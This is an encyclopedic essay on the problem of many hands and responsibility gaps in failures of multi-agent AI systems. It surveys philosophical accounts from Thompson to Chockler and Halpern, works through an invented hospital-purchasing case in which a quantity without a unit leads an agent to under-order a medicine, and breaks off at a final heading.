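# The problem of many hands in failures of multi-agent AI systems

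## What the problem of many hands is, and how it arises among AI agents

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding any individual responsible for an outcome to which many contributed. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named it in 1980 when writing about government, and other scholars have since found it in companies, healthcare, finance and engineering. It has recently become a question about AI agents, which are systems in which a model (the trained program behind a product such as a chatbot) chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, usually through software tools. In a multi-agent system, several agents pass tasks, data or instructions to one another, and the agents, the tools and the software that connects them often come from different companies. If such a system does damage, each company can say, often truthfully, that it supplied only a part.

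### From government offices to software

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, observed that many officials contribute in many ways to the decisions of a modern state, which makes it hard to ascribe moral responsibility for a decision to any one of them. He thought that the usual replies, which assign all responsibility to the person at the top of the hierarchy or spread it over the collective, distorted the idea of responsibility. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, returned to the problem with terrorist attacks, oil spills and bank failures in mind. He argued that sanctions on individuals tend to fall on people who could not have prevented the outcome, or else let officials "take responsibility" without facing consequences. Sanctions on the organisation alone treat all its members as equally to blame or equally excused, whatever each of them did. He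 was concerned with incentives as well as fairness, since a sanction does little to encourage care if it punishes conduct that people could not reasonably have thought they were responsible for.

*Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart, 2015) gives a stricter definition. As quoted in a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the problem occurs when one can reasonably hold the collective morally responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any of the individuals morally responsible for it. Thompson's officials may well be individually responsible but hard to identify. On the stricter definition, no member of the group is responsible, so further investigation would not find one who is. A textbook note from Oxford University Press, *The problem of many hands*, covers both situations, because it includes cases where assigning responsibility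 to each member is "difficult or impossible". The difference matters because better records can help when assigning responsibility is difficult, but not when it is impossible.

The strict definition also requires a group that could be held responsible for the outcome. According to the review, the book includes organised groups, people who act jointly, and "occasional collections", whose members share no aim but could reasonably be expected to organise themselves to avoid a harm. Software suppliers connected only through an interface could qualify only as an occasional collection, if at all.

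In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of many hands in computing as one of four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, restates the four for machine learning. Many hands is a barrier because the most visible cause of a mishap is often far removed from the decision that led to it. "Bugs" are a barrier because builders treat errors as a natural hazard of software, for which nobody is answerable. The computer becomes a scapegoat when people blame the machine, which cannot bear blame, and stop looking for the humans responsible. Ownership without liability means that software companies claim strong property rights in their products while their licence terms disclaim responsibility for the damage those products do.

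Nissenbaum found many hands at several levels. A company may have no single person who makes all the development decisions, separate groups of engineers write separate modules, software depends on other people's software, and the hardware may be at fault instead of the code. Multi-agent systems mostly make software depend more on other people's software. Cooper and colleagues add that many machine-learning systems contain a pre-trained model that is already the product of many hands. This is true of nearly every AI agent.

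### What people mean by "responsible"

Arguments about the problem of many hands quickly go wrong when people use "responsibility" in different senses. The opening chapter of van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart's book lists nine senses, and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) uses four. For AI agents, it helps to distinguish five.

Causal responsibility means having been a cause, as an earthquake can be responsible for a hundred deaths. Porter and colleagues recommend a test that counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Under this test, one harm can have many causes, and the test does not rank them. Blameworthiness means that blame would be appropriate. Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to others and to face consequences for it. Cooper and colleagues, following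 the political scientist Mark Bovens, describe an actor who must answer to a forum, such as a public authority or an oversight committee. Liability is the legal duty to pay for a harm, which need not imply moral blame. Forward-looking duty is responsibility for future outcomes, such as a railway's obligation to see that its passengers arrive safely.

Responsibility in one sense can depend on responsibility in another. In van de Poel's example, a shipping company may deserve blame for a disaster because it failed in its duty to hire qualified crew and inspect its ships. But one sense can also apply without another. The law can make somebody pay for a harm that nobody is to blame for, and several people can be to blame for a harm that it was nobody's job to prevent. The review reports that the 2015 book gives a separate version of the many-hands problem for each of its five normative senses.

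Blame has the most demanding conditions. A party is usually to blame only if it could have acted otherwise (control), knew or should have known what its conduct might bring about (knowledge), and fell short of some standard (wrongdoing). Control and knowledge go back to Aristotle, and Thompson keeps both when he excuses people who acted under compulsion or in ignorance, unless the ignorance was deliberate or negligent. Nissenbaum takes wrongdoing from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who analysed blame as causation plus fault. These conditions are open to dispute. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that philosophers still disagree about whether moral responsibility requires free will. Such disputes matter less to the problem of many hands than the fact that dividing up a task tends to weaken all three conditions at once. Each contributor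 controls one step, knows about that step and perhaps its neighbours, and can meet the standards for its own step.

### Along the chain, party by party

The developer trains the underlying model and decides when to release it. It can change the model's general behavior, such as how readily the model asks a question when an instruction is unclear. A developer that hosts its own model can see the requests that arrive, though seldom the business context behind them. It can't see the requests if a customer runs a downloaded copy.

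An orchestrator is software that splits a task and hands the parts to agents or tools. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, describe one producing a financial report. It sends one agent to search for market news and company filings, has another extract the revenue and income figures, gives the results to an agent that can run code and analyse trends, and writes the summary itself. The firm that sells an orchestrator can change what information the orchestrator passes on, in what form and after which checks. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes an orchestrator as nominally in charge but able to see little of how a sub-agent reasons, while the sub-agent controls its own step but lacks the wider context.

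The tool provider supplies a service or program that an agent calls, such as a search engine or a stock database. It can change what the tool returns and how clearly the documentation explains it. It sees the calls that come in but rarely learns what an agent did with the answer.

The operator, which some laws call the deployer, configures and runs the system for its own purposes. It chooses the components, sets the agents' permissions and decides whether a person must approve an action before it happens. It usually knows better than anyone else in the chain what the consequences of a mistake would be. But it cannot retrain the model or rewrite a tool that someone else built, and often it cannot inspect the inner workings of either.

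The user sees only what the interface displays and can change little besides the request, but may still be blamed for an accident as the human nearest to it. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* uses the researcher Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for the position of people who bear the liability for failures they could not have prevented.

Even the instruction a model acts on comes from several sources. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists a system prompt (the model's standing instructions), a user prompt, text the model itself generates, and whatever tools, other agents and sensors return. The paper also connects the problem of many hands with the "responsibility gap", Andreas Matthias's 2004 term for harms from machines whose behaviour their makers cannot foresee.

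Shared protocols let agents from different firms call each other. Two well-known examples are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024 to connect models with tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google Cloud published in 2025 to connect agents with agents. Tomašev and colleagues treat these protocols as the infrastructure through which agents discover and combine one another's skills. An operator may therefore depend on services it did not specifically choose. A protocol fixes the form of a message but cannot ensure that the sender and receiver interpret it the same way. For example, a valid message may contain a number without a unit.

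No party in the chain sees all of it. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, reaches the same conclusion about providers, integrators, deployers and overseers. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) criticize the European Union's AI Act for allocating duties on the tacit assumption that the roles are clear. They argue that agents widen the existing gaps between what model providers, system providers and deployers know.

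### Many agents are not yet many hands

The number of agents is a poor measure of how many parties might be responsible. Porter and colleagues take the standard view that current AI systems can bear neither legal nor moral responsibility, while people and institutions can bear both. If a company runs a thousand agents, an error can start in any of them, but the company is still only one institution. Thompson's original problem remains among its managers and engineers, much as it would in a company without any AI.

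Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, which lost money. Anthropic then repeated the experiment with better models and a second agent as "CEO". At the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, the improved system lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The CEO agent added another point at which a decision could go wrong, but it did not add another company that might have to explain the outcome.

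Some of the recent literature does not distinguish between adding agents and adding people or companies. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* finds a many-hands problem wherever many agents interact to reach a collective action, and *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* lists orchestrators and sub-agents alongside human designers and operators. This is fair for tracing a fault, because every extra agent is one more place to look. It is misleading for working out who could be to blame or could pay, because the number of such parties grows only when more people or companies are involved. Separate companies also bring separate records and contracts. A minority of philosophers hold that a machine could be morally responsible. If they are right about some future system, that system would also count among those who could be to blame.

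### A hospital runs out of a medicine

In an invented case, a hospital group buys its medicines through a purchasing system that runs on AI agents, and a pharmacist has asked the system to keep the shelves full. One night the system queries a stock tool for how much of a certain medicine the hospitals need, and the tool returns "500". This means 500 boxes of ten vials each, but the answer doesn't include the unit. The orchestrator passes the number on without checking the unit. The wholesaler's order form counts single vials, and the model guesses that 500 means vials, though it could have sent the pharmacist a question. It orders 500 vials, or 50 boxes, a tenth of what the hospitals need. Nobody reviews the order because the hospital group has switched off the approval step to save time. The medicine runs out, and the resulting emergency purchases, postponed operations and injuries to patients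 amount to $10 million in harm.

Every part of the system met its specification, and any one of four precautions would have averted the harm.

| Party | What its specification required | What would have averted the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tool provider | The tool returns the quantity as a number | Returning "500 boxes" |
| Supplier of the orchestrator | The software delivers well-formed messages | Rejecting a quantity that has no unit |
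| Developer | The model completes tasks, with a warning that it may fill in missing details | Training the model to ask when a unit is missing |
| Hospital group | The approval step is optional | Having a pharmacist approve each order |

Thompson begins with the ordinary test of causation, under which an act or omission is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. All four omissions pass this test, so each party is a cause of the whole $10 million, and the test gives no way to divide it among them. Each party can also correctly say that three others could have stopped the order.

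Blame is harder to assign. Each of the four parties controlled its own step, but none had all the facts that would have made the danger obvious. The tool provider knew that its figures were in boxes but not what an agent would do with them. The hospital group knew what a shortage would do to patients but not that the unit was missing. The developer and the orchestrator's supplier may never have heard of the medicine. Whether any of them should have known more is a further question. Whether any of them did wrong depends on the standard of conduct. Nobody did if a specification sets that standard, but perhaps all four did if it is what a careful supplier or hospital would do.

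The example is simpler than real cases, which seldom offer four precautions that would each have worked, but the type of failure is fairly ordinary. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a bug in which a sub-agent that had called a tool over MCP could not hand control back to the agent above it. It also cites Cemri and colleagues, who attributed 36.9% of the failures they studied in seven multi-agent frameworks to misalignment between agents, a category that includes communication breakdowns, context lost in handoffs, and conflicting outputs. That figure describes failures in software frameworks, not the rate of accidents in hospitals or elsewhere, but it does suggest that a failure between agents is a sensible choice for an invented example.

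### How the question entered AI safety

AI safety research has mostly studied how to make a single system behave, and has addressed the problem of many hands only in passing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a long report for the Cooperative AI Foundation on how groups of agents can fail, gives the problem one paragraph under the heading "Accountability Diffusion". It compares the problem to the diffusion of responsibility in human groups and to the bystander effect, in which witnesses to an emergency are less likely to help when others are present. Hammond, Chan and colleagues think advanced AI makes this more complex, because agents working together may produce effects that are difficult or even impossible to attribute to any one of them. They call for mechanisms that divide credit, blame and responsibility among AI systems acting jointly, and that give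 the agents an incentive to limit collective harms.

In the hospital case, apportioning blame among agents might help engineers find the faulty step, or help a developer train better agents, but it would not settle which of the four organisations owes the patients an explanation or compensation. Hammond and colleagues do discuss the liability of people and companies elsewhere in the report. They point out that even when a single agent causes harm, it will often be unclear who, if anyone, is liable, before the question of dividing responsibility among several agents arises.

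*Distributional AGI Safety*, a December 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, mentions the problem in one sentence. Its main concern is patchwork AGI, general capability that arises from a network of agents none of which has it alone. Tomašev and colleagues write in the paper that a "problem of many hands" makes it challenging to track accountability in large multi-agent systems, and that centralised oversight may not be possible. The word "track" suggests that somebody is accountable but hard to identify. Hammond and colleagues write that effects may be impossible to attribute to any one agent, which leaves open the possibility that in some cases nobody is accountable.

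## The view that some harms leave nobody fully responsible

In its strong form, this view holds that human decisions can lead to a harm for which no individual is to blame. In its weaker form, some people are to blame, but not for all of the harm. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024) describes two disasters that philosophers have used to support the weaker form: the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the crash of an airliner into Mount Erebus in Antarctica. In each case some individuals were responsible, but according to leading theories their combined responsibility does not cover all the harm. Other philosophers deny that such gaps in responsibility exist, and Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks AI produces an abundance of responsibility instead.

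Two separate arguments support the view. One is about machines that learn, and it would apply even if a single inventor built and ran the machine. The other is about the number of contributors and does not depend on any of them using AI.

### Matthias on machines that learn

The first argument comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. It has five steps:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could choose among alternative actions in the light of them.
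2. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine has this control and passes it to the operator through the operating manual, which specifies how the machine will behave.
3. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, in response to people and situations that the manufacturer cannot predict.
4. For some of what the machine does, therefore, neither the manufacturer nor the operator has enough control.
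5. It would be unjust to hold either of them responsible for those actions, and there is nobody else to hold responsible.

Matthias illustrates the second step with a candle. If a man uses a candle properly and still burns down his house, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. For the later steps he imagines a Mars rover that photographs the ground it crosses, records how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to choose its route. The rover falls into a hole, but the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly written, and that the rover acted on experience it gathered on Mars.

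Matthias accepts that some accidents have always been nobody's fault, and that society shares their cost through taxes and insurance. He thinks learning machines will make such cases much more common, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, and its maker cannot remove them without also removing the learning. He also does not think society could realistically give these machines up.

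The third step fits current AI agents only loosely, because many of them run on a model that stays fixed after training, although an agent may keep notes from one task to the next. But Matthias also relies on the fact that people cannot read a neural network's knowledge directly and must infer it from tests, which makes even a fixed model hard to predict.

The fourth step is the weakest. A maker who cannot predict a particular action may still know that actions of that kind will sometimes occur, and may still control whether the machine is released. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote about an elevator that learns traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. He writes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning, but calls that "a different point". It may be the main point in deciding who is to blame. In another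 example, a programmer tunes a cancer-diagnosis system so that it rarely misses a cancer but raises more false alarms. Matthias concludes that the programmer did the best he could. That may be true, but he controlled which kind of error patients would face more often, and someone could fairly ask him to defend that choice.

### Whether the AI gap is only many hands

Matthias's argument doesn't rely on the number of people involved. Llorca Albareda (2024) nevertheless claims in *Uncovering the Gap* that the responsibility gap reduces to one of two older problems, depending on what sort of agent an AI system is. If the system is a moral agent that can bear responsibility, the problem is how a group can be a responsible agent, known as the problem of collective agency. If it is a moral agent that cannot bear responsibility, or is not a moral agent at all, the problem is one of many hands. The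 2025 article of the same title presents the result as a choice between reducing the gap to the problem of many hands and giving up on individual responsibility in favour of holding collectives responsible.

Suppose one inventor builds and runs the rover alone, and it learns a route that takes it through a neighbour's greenhouse. Only one person is involved, so the problem of many hands can't explain why it is hard to blame her. If Matthias is right about control, the gap already exists and adding more people who also lack control would not create it, while if he is wrong, there was no gap to reduce.

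Llorca Albareda could reply that hardly anybody builds modern AI alone. The paper says that AI adds new things to be responsible for, such as large datasets and training criteria, and many people usually have a part in those. This is true of commercial agents, where the problem of many hands and the unpredictability of the model nearly always occur together. But that does not make one reducible to the other, and the difference affects the remedy. If one company agreed to answer for everything its suppliers did, the problem of many hands would mostly disappear for people outside the company, but the model would be just as unpredictable.

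### The argument from numbers

The second argument applies even when the machines involved do not learn. Each contributor may have met a reasonable standard of conduct, added very little to the risk, or been unable to foresee what the others would do. Any of these can wholly or partly excuse a contributor, even if the contributions together cause a disaster.

Made-up figures for the hospital case show how small each party's contribution can look. Suppose each of the four parties expects each of the others to take its precaution 90% of the time, independently. A party that omits its own precaution then runs a one-in-a-thousand risk (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) that nobody catches the missing unit. With $10 million at stake, that is an average harm of $10,000 each time a quantity arrives without a unit. If blame depends on the risk a party had reason to think it was running, the combined blame of four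 parties who each ran a $10,000 risk is far less than the blame for deliberately causing $10 million of harm. If the precaution would have cost more than $10,000 each time, there may be no blame at all. This argument depends on each party having good grounds for relying on the others. If the whole industry leaves out units and any supplier could easily have found this out, a supplier can't use the one-in-a-thousand figure as an excuse.

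### What Braham and van Hees prove

The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees have made the argument from numbers more exact, but in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009) they called "in principle" claims about shortfalls in individual responsibility "too quick". On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if three conditions hold: she can act intentionally and tell right from wrong, her conduct was a cause of the outcome, and she had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. Porter and colleagues recommend the same causal test. A responsibility void occurs when several people's actions produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible.

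Their 2011 work on committees divides voids into causal, normative and epistemic ones, according to their source. In a causal void, nobody's conduct counts as a cause of the outcome. Such a void is hard to create under their test, because when several people's actions together produce an outcome, at least some of those actions are normally necessary elements of a set of conditions sufficient for it.

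A normative void exists only if a moral rule forbids the alternative action. In the standard example, which Da Silva recounts from the philosopher Philip Pettit, a three-member committee in an employee-owned firm must decide whether to cut pay to fund safety measures. The committee votes separately on whether the danger is serious, whether the measures would work and whether the staff could bear the cut. Each member votes no on a different question and yes on the other two, so each opposes the cut. But every question passes by two votes to one, and the cut goes through. Pettit concludes that no member is responsible. Braham and van Hees reply that any member could have stopped the cut by voting against her real opinion on one question, so there is a void only if morality forbids her to do that.

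In an epistemic void, everyone has a false but justified belief that leads them to assign zero probability to the circumstances in which their action would matter. Braham and van Hees thought the conditions for a void were rather peculiar, and concluded that voids are unlikely in committees. Duijf and Van De Putte, in *The problem of no hands* (2021), later proved that certain procedures rule out voids, including those in which a group votes on separate criteria and combines the results by a monotonic rule (roughly, one under which more support for a criterion never counts against the proposal).

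However, a chain of suppliers is not a committee, and Braham and van Hees (2018) admit in *Voids or Fragmentation* that their reassuring arguments are not very convincing outside committees. Their example is two friends who agree to meet but forget to say where. One goes to Grand Central Station and the other to Café Central. Each is responsible for where she went but not for the failure to meet, because neither had an option that made that failure less likely. Coordination failures can be much more serious, and Braham and van Hees cite a case from Indian share-cropping that one economist considers a source of poverty.

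Their main theorem is that any decision procedure that is both uniform and complete must be dictatorial. A procedure is uniform if everyone who is responsible for some feature of the outcome is responsible for exactly the same features, complete if it never leaves a void, and dictatorial if a single person can force any outcome she likes. When uniformity fails, responsibility is fragmented. In their example, a hiring committee's vote is tied between Alice, Ben and Charlie, and the chair breaks the tie for Ben. Alice and Ben are social choice theorists, while Charlie is an econometrician. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the hiring of a social choice theorist but not for the hiring of a man, and the reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie.

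The theorem gives the strong form of the view less support than it may seem to. It shows that in every non-dictatorial procedure, some combination of choices and beliefs would produce a void or fragmentation, but it doesn't show how often this happens. A procedure can also exclude voids by allowing fragmentation, as Braham and van Hees recommend. They also assume that people have the relevant knowledge about their situation, and AI suppliers often lack it.

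Fragmentation has its own drawbacks. To compare two members' shares of responsibility, someone must weigh the features of the outcome against one another, and anyone trying to escape blame can dispute the weights. For example, a company that supplied a tool and a hospital that skipped a check could argue about the weights for years.

### When every component works as specified

Recent work suggests that interacting agents make the strong form more plausible. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, a narrative review of 21 publications from 2022 to 2025, contrasts such systems with older decision-support tools, whose errors people could often trace to an algorithm or a user's input. According to the review, outcomes in a multi-agent system come from negotiation and intermediate steps that may be opaque even to developers. *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence,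 and Adoption Readiness*, a study of Romanian healthcare professionals, predicts that questions about oversight and about which step introduced an error will multiply across agents and handoffs.

These claims are mostly about faults that are hard to find. If an intermediate step introduced the error, that step was faulty, and better records might reveal it. The strong form of the view requires cases with no faulty step. Such cases are certainly possible, because a specification defines how one component should respond to its inputs, and two components can both meet their specifications while one counts in boxes and the other in vials. But evidence of how often this happens is missing, since neither healthcare paper bases its claim on a count of real accidents.

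*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* attributes responsibility gaps to the way people structure delegation rather than to complexity. Its cases include the Golem and Talos, the bronze giant of Greek myth, which are weak evidence about software. The point is still fair, because somebody decided to connect components whose specifications did not mention units, and that decision can be careless even if every component is sound.

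### Four gaps, and what a chain of companies adds to them

The arguments so far have been about blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) think this focus, which they find in Matthias, is too narrow. They distinguish four gaps, and a chain of companies can widen each of them.

| Gap | What is missing | What a chain of companies adds |
|---|---|---|
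| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | More parties with a legitimate excuse |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their decisions to one another | Trade secrets, on top of a model that is hard to explain |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | Private contractors who do not answer to the public |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | Engineers who are unsure which duties are theirs |

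The chain of contributors matters most for culpability and public accountability. For culpability, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a partly automated car that involves a driver, a manufacturer, two technology suppliers, data from other drivers, and several public agencies. When it crashes, each party may truthfully say that it could not have predicted or prevented the crash. For public accountability, they cite private contractors that ran welfare systems for some US states and could not or would not disclose why those systems had failed. Moral accountability depends less on the chain, because a doctor who relies on a deep-learning diagnosis may be unable to explain it to her patient even if her own hospital built the system.

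Some of these gaps are easier to narrow than others. A contract can require a supplier to keep records and explain a failure, which helps with both kinds of accountability even if nobody deserves blame.

### What blame remains in the hospital

The hospital case looks rather like the friends' failed meeting, since the stock tool counted in boxes, the wholesaler's form counted in vials, and neither choice was wrong by itself. But the friends had no better option, whereas the tool provider could easily have added the word "boxes". The provider did not know how an agent would use the number, but it knew that other people's software would read it, so it still bears some of the blame.

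The developer has the best claim to Matthias's excuse, because nobody programmed the model to guess vials. But it knew that the model sometimes fills in missing details, so any blame is for releasing it anyway, and the developer's published warning reduces that blame. The orchestrator's supplier neither knew about the medicine nor controlled the guess, so its blame depends on whether a careful supplier would have checked for units. The hospital group probably deserves the most blame. It could not inspect the model or rewrite the tool, but it controlled the approval step and switched it off to save time, knowing what a shortage would do to patients.

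None of the four could justifiably have given zero probability to a mistake, so this is not an epistemic void. The weaker form of the view fits much better, because there are perhaps three or four modest faults and none seems proportionate to injured patients and a $10 million loss.

A real responsibility void would need a different example. Suppose every message states its unit and a pharmacist approves every order. One night, the agents of thirty hospital groups react to the same news of a possible shortage. Each places a sensible precautionary order, and together the orders empty the wholesaler's warehouse. If nobody had reason to expect this, it is hard to say who did wrong. But that excuse would work only the first time, because afterwards everyone would know it can happen.

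### Danaher on gaps worth having

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome, although most people who find one want to close it. His reason is that people often face tragic choices, in which no option satisfies every moral claim. They can deceive themselves about the choice, delegate it, or make it themselves and bear the psychological consequences. Delegating to another person moves the burden to that person, whereas delegating to a machine reduces the burden, but only if people accept the resulting responsibility gap.

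The hospital faces a tragic choice when the medicine is running out and somebody has to decide which patients get the last vials. A doctor might be troubled by that decision for years, and an agent that ranked the patients could spare her from making it. But Danaher's argument does not cover the faulty order itself, because nobody faced a dilemma about whether to include a unit, and so a responsibility gap there would not relieve anyone of a tragic choice.

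Even for tragic choices, the person who would have had to decide gets the relief, while others bear much of the harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci had already listed some of these harms: victims are less likely to be compensated, and people have no proper target for their resentment and may look for a scapegoat, a risk they credit to Danaher's earlier work. They agree that some gaps in culpability are acceptable, but doubt that a proposal by the philosophers Simpson and Müller gives a fair way to choose which. The proposal compares AI with bridges, which occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, while its meaning for AI is still disputed. Danaher needs a similar test for which choices are tragic enough. The objection about compensation is easier for him to meet because,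 as a review in Jotwell notes, he is concerned more with moral responsibility than with legal liability. A hospital could excuse its doctors from blame for an agent's ranking and still compensate the patients who went without.

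## The view that the people involved remain responsible

Thompson agreed that the individual mistakes behind a disaster can add up to much less than the disaster itself. But he thought that officials escape blame far more often than their excuses justify, and he defended personal responsibility against its critics. Several philosophers of technology now argue similarly that the people who built an AI system, released it or gave it orders remain responsible for what they did, even if the system was unpredictable or other people were also at fault.

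### Thompson on officials' excuses

*Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) describes a familiar ritual in which a leader accepts the blame for an organisation's failure. The leader usually suffers few consequences, and the search for other responsible people often stops. Blaming only the organisation is no better, because its members still bear many of the consequences and have to carry out the reforms. Thompson does not object to fining an organisation as long as the inquiry doesn't end there. He thinks the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 ended its inquiry too early, because it declined to judge individuals. The commission reported that "information was not shared" without naming anyone who had failed to share it, so reformers could not tell which jobs to redesign.

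Under Thompson's alternative, personal responsibility, officials answer for outcomes they helped to cause unless ignorance or compulsion excuses them. Who remains responsible then depends mostly on how broadly these excuses are interpreted, and Thompson interprets them narrowly.

The excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is often true in a large organisation, where one person can easily replace another. But if it excuses the person who acted, it also excuses the person who would have replaced them, and so on until nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other act sufficient to produce it.

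Thompson rejects an executive's plea of ignorance if she should have known that mistakes were probable, for example because a drilling crew had strong incentives to finish quickly. She need not have foreseen that a particular crew would skip a particular procedure. Officials who plead compulsion by saying "I had no choice" usually mean that they did not choose their options. Regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but they could still have insisted on more spending on safety. Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of anonymous student notes on the 1980 essay, lists one more excuse, "It's not my job", which can be acceptable if the office is far removed from the decision.

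Suppliers of AI components could use all of these excuses. In the hospital case, the company that sold the orchestrator could truthfully say that it had never heard of the medicine. That isn't enough on Thompson's standard, because numbers without units are such a common mistake in software that a competent supplier should expect them. He also recommends describing the outcome narrowly, because it may be easy to find out who switched off the approval step even when it is impossible to name anyone responsible for "the shortage".

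Thompson proposes appointing overseers to deal with harm that exceeds the sum of what individuals did wrong. They would monitor the organisation's structure and recommend changes, so that everyone knows whom to blame if the overseers neglect that duty. He notes the irony that this remedy creates more hands. The overseers must be independent and know the organisation well, but he admits that these requirements conflict, because the best information often comes from friends inside the organisation.

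A chain of suppliers is harder to oversee than most of the agencies Thompson wrote about, because no company in it has authority over all the others. The hospital group could appoint someone to oversee its own purchasing, but that person could only ask the tool provider to add units, or demand them in the next contract.

### Release, command and control

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts writers into those who doubt that AI creates responsibility gaps, those who accept the gaps without much concern, and those who find them worrying. Tigard, a doubter, argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) against both the pessimists, who want to scale back or halt AI systems, and the optimists, who think there is a gap but that people can bridge it. He thinks moral responsibility is flexible enough to cover new technology. We can attribute an act to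 someone, ask for her reasons, or hold her to account, and if one of these fails, the others may still be possible. For example, an engineer can explain why her company released a model even if she cannot explain why it guessed "vials".

If nobody can predict a system's behaviour, the obvious place to look for blame is the decision to release it, which Matthias set aside. A company that sells an agent knowing that nobody can tell what it will do with an incomplete instruction has a poor excuse in the agent's unpredictability, because that was already a reason for caution. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, puts the burden of proof on the pessimists, challenging them to say when responsibility gaps actually occur and why anyone should be concerned about them if they do.

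Champagne's *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* addresses the challenge about concern. Autonomous robots make decisions as adults do but don't have adults' feelings, so the bad consequences of their decisions can't hurt them. Most people would rather avoid that combination. This is a fair reason to dislike such robots, but it doesn't show that the people who built or deployed them are blameless.

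In a 2019 article on autonomous weapons, Johannes Himmelreich argues that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. The case for a responsibility gap assumes that commanders have no control over whether the weapon does harm, and he rejects that assumption. His argument relies on the control that command provides, while the answer Thompson rejected, in which the person at the top takes the blame, relies on rank. In the hospital case, the argument applies well to the managers who deployed the purchasing system and decided that it could order without approval. It gives little reason to hold the tool provider responsible, because the provider commands nobody.

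Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue in a 2023 article that responsibility gaps do not exist. On their view, some harms done by autonomous machines are blameless, so nobody ought to bear any blame for them. For other harms, the blame is indirect and belongs to people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. A responsibility gap would require blame that somebody ought to bear but nobody can, and they find none in either case. They think control may be missing instead. A machine should be built so that its risks are morally acceptable, and one that is not has a "control gap". Veluwenkamp's *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

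Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's argument works well for the thirty hospital groups whose agents each placed sensible orders and together emptied a warehouse. That harm was plausibly blameless the first time, and the right response is to improve control over the agents before it happens again. The argument works less well when several people each took slightly too little care. Somebody is then to blame, as Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would expect, but the blame still looks small compared with the harm. Whether any responsibility is missing depends on how the responsibility of several people combines. Kiener (2025) thinks that numerous agents can be responsible for the same harm, which makes sense only if one party's responsibility doesn't reduce another's.

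### Why the shares need not add up to 100%

In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern define a party's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would have made the party's act decisive. A party whose act was not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, any one of the six could have reversed the result, so k is 0 and each scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before any one voter could reverse the result, so k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6.

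In the original hospital case, any one of the four precautions would have averted the harm, so each party's omission was decisive without any other change. Therefore k is 0, and all four parties score 1.

Now suppose that any two omissions would have been enough to cause the shortage. All four parties still omit their precautions, so one party acting alone would not have prevented it. A party's omission would be decisive only if two of the other three parties took their precautions. That would leave two omissions, just enough to cause the shortage, and the party could prevent it by acting. So k is 2, and each party scores 1/3.

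The four scores add up to 4 in the original case and to 4/3 in the altered one. If a fifth company had also left out a check that would have averted the original harm, the total would have risen to 5 and nobody's score would have fallen. By contrast, the compensation is for a loss of $10 million to the patients and hospitals, so the more companies pay, the less each one has to pay. Thompson also separates responsibility from compensation, holding that one official can be more responsible than another without owing a proportionate share of it.

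If several parties can each be fully responsible for the same outcome, their shares don't have to reach any total. This weakens the argument that some responsibility must be missing because no party's share is large enough. Chockler (2016) also reports, in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, that the measure captures, at a qualitative level, how people allocate responsibility. But it measures how much an act mattered, not how bad the act was, so four faults may each have been decisive even though all of them were small.

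### What each party had reason to believe

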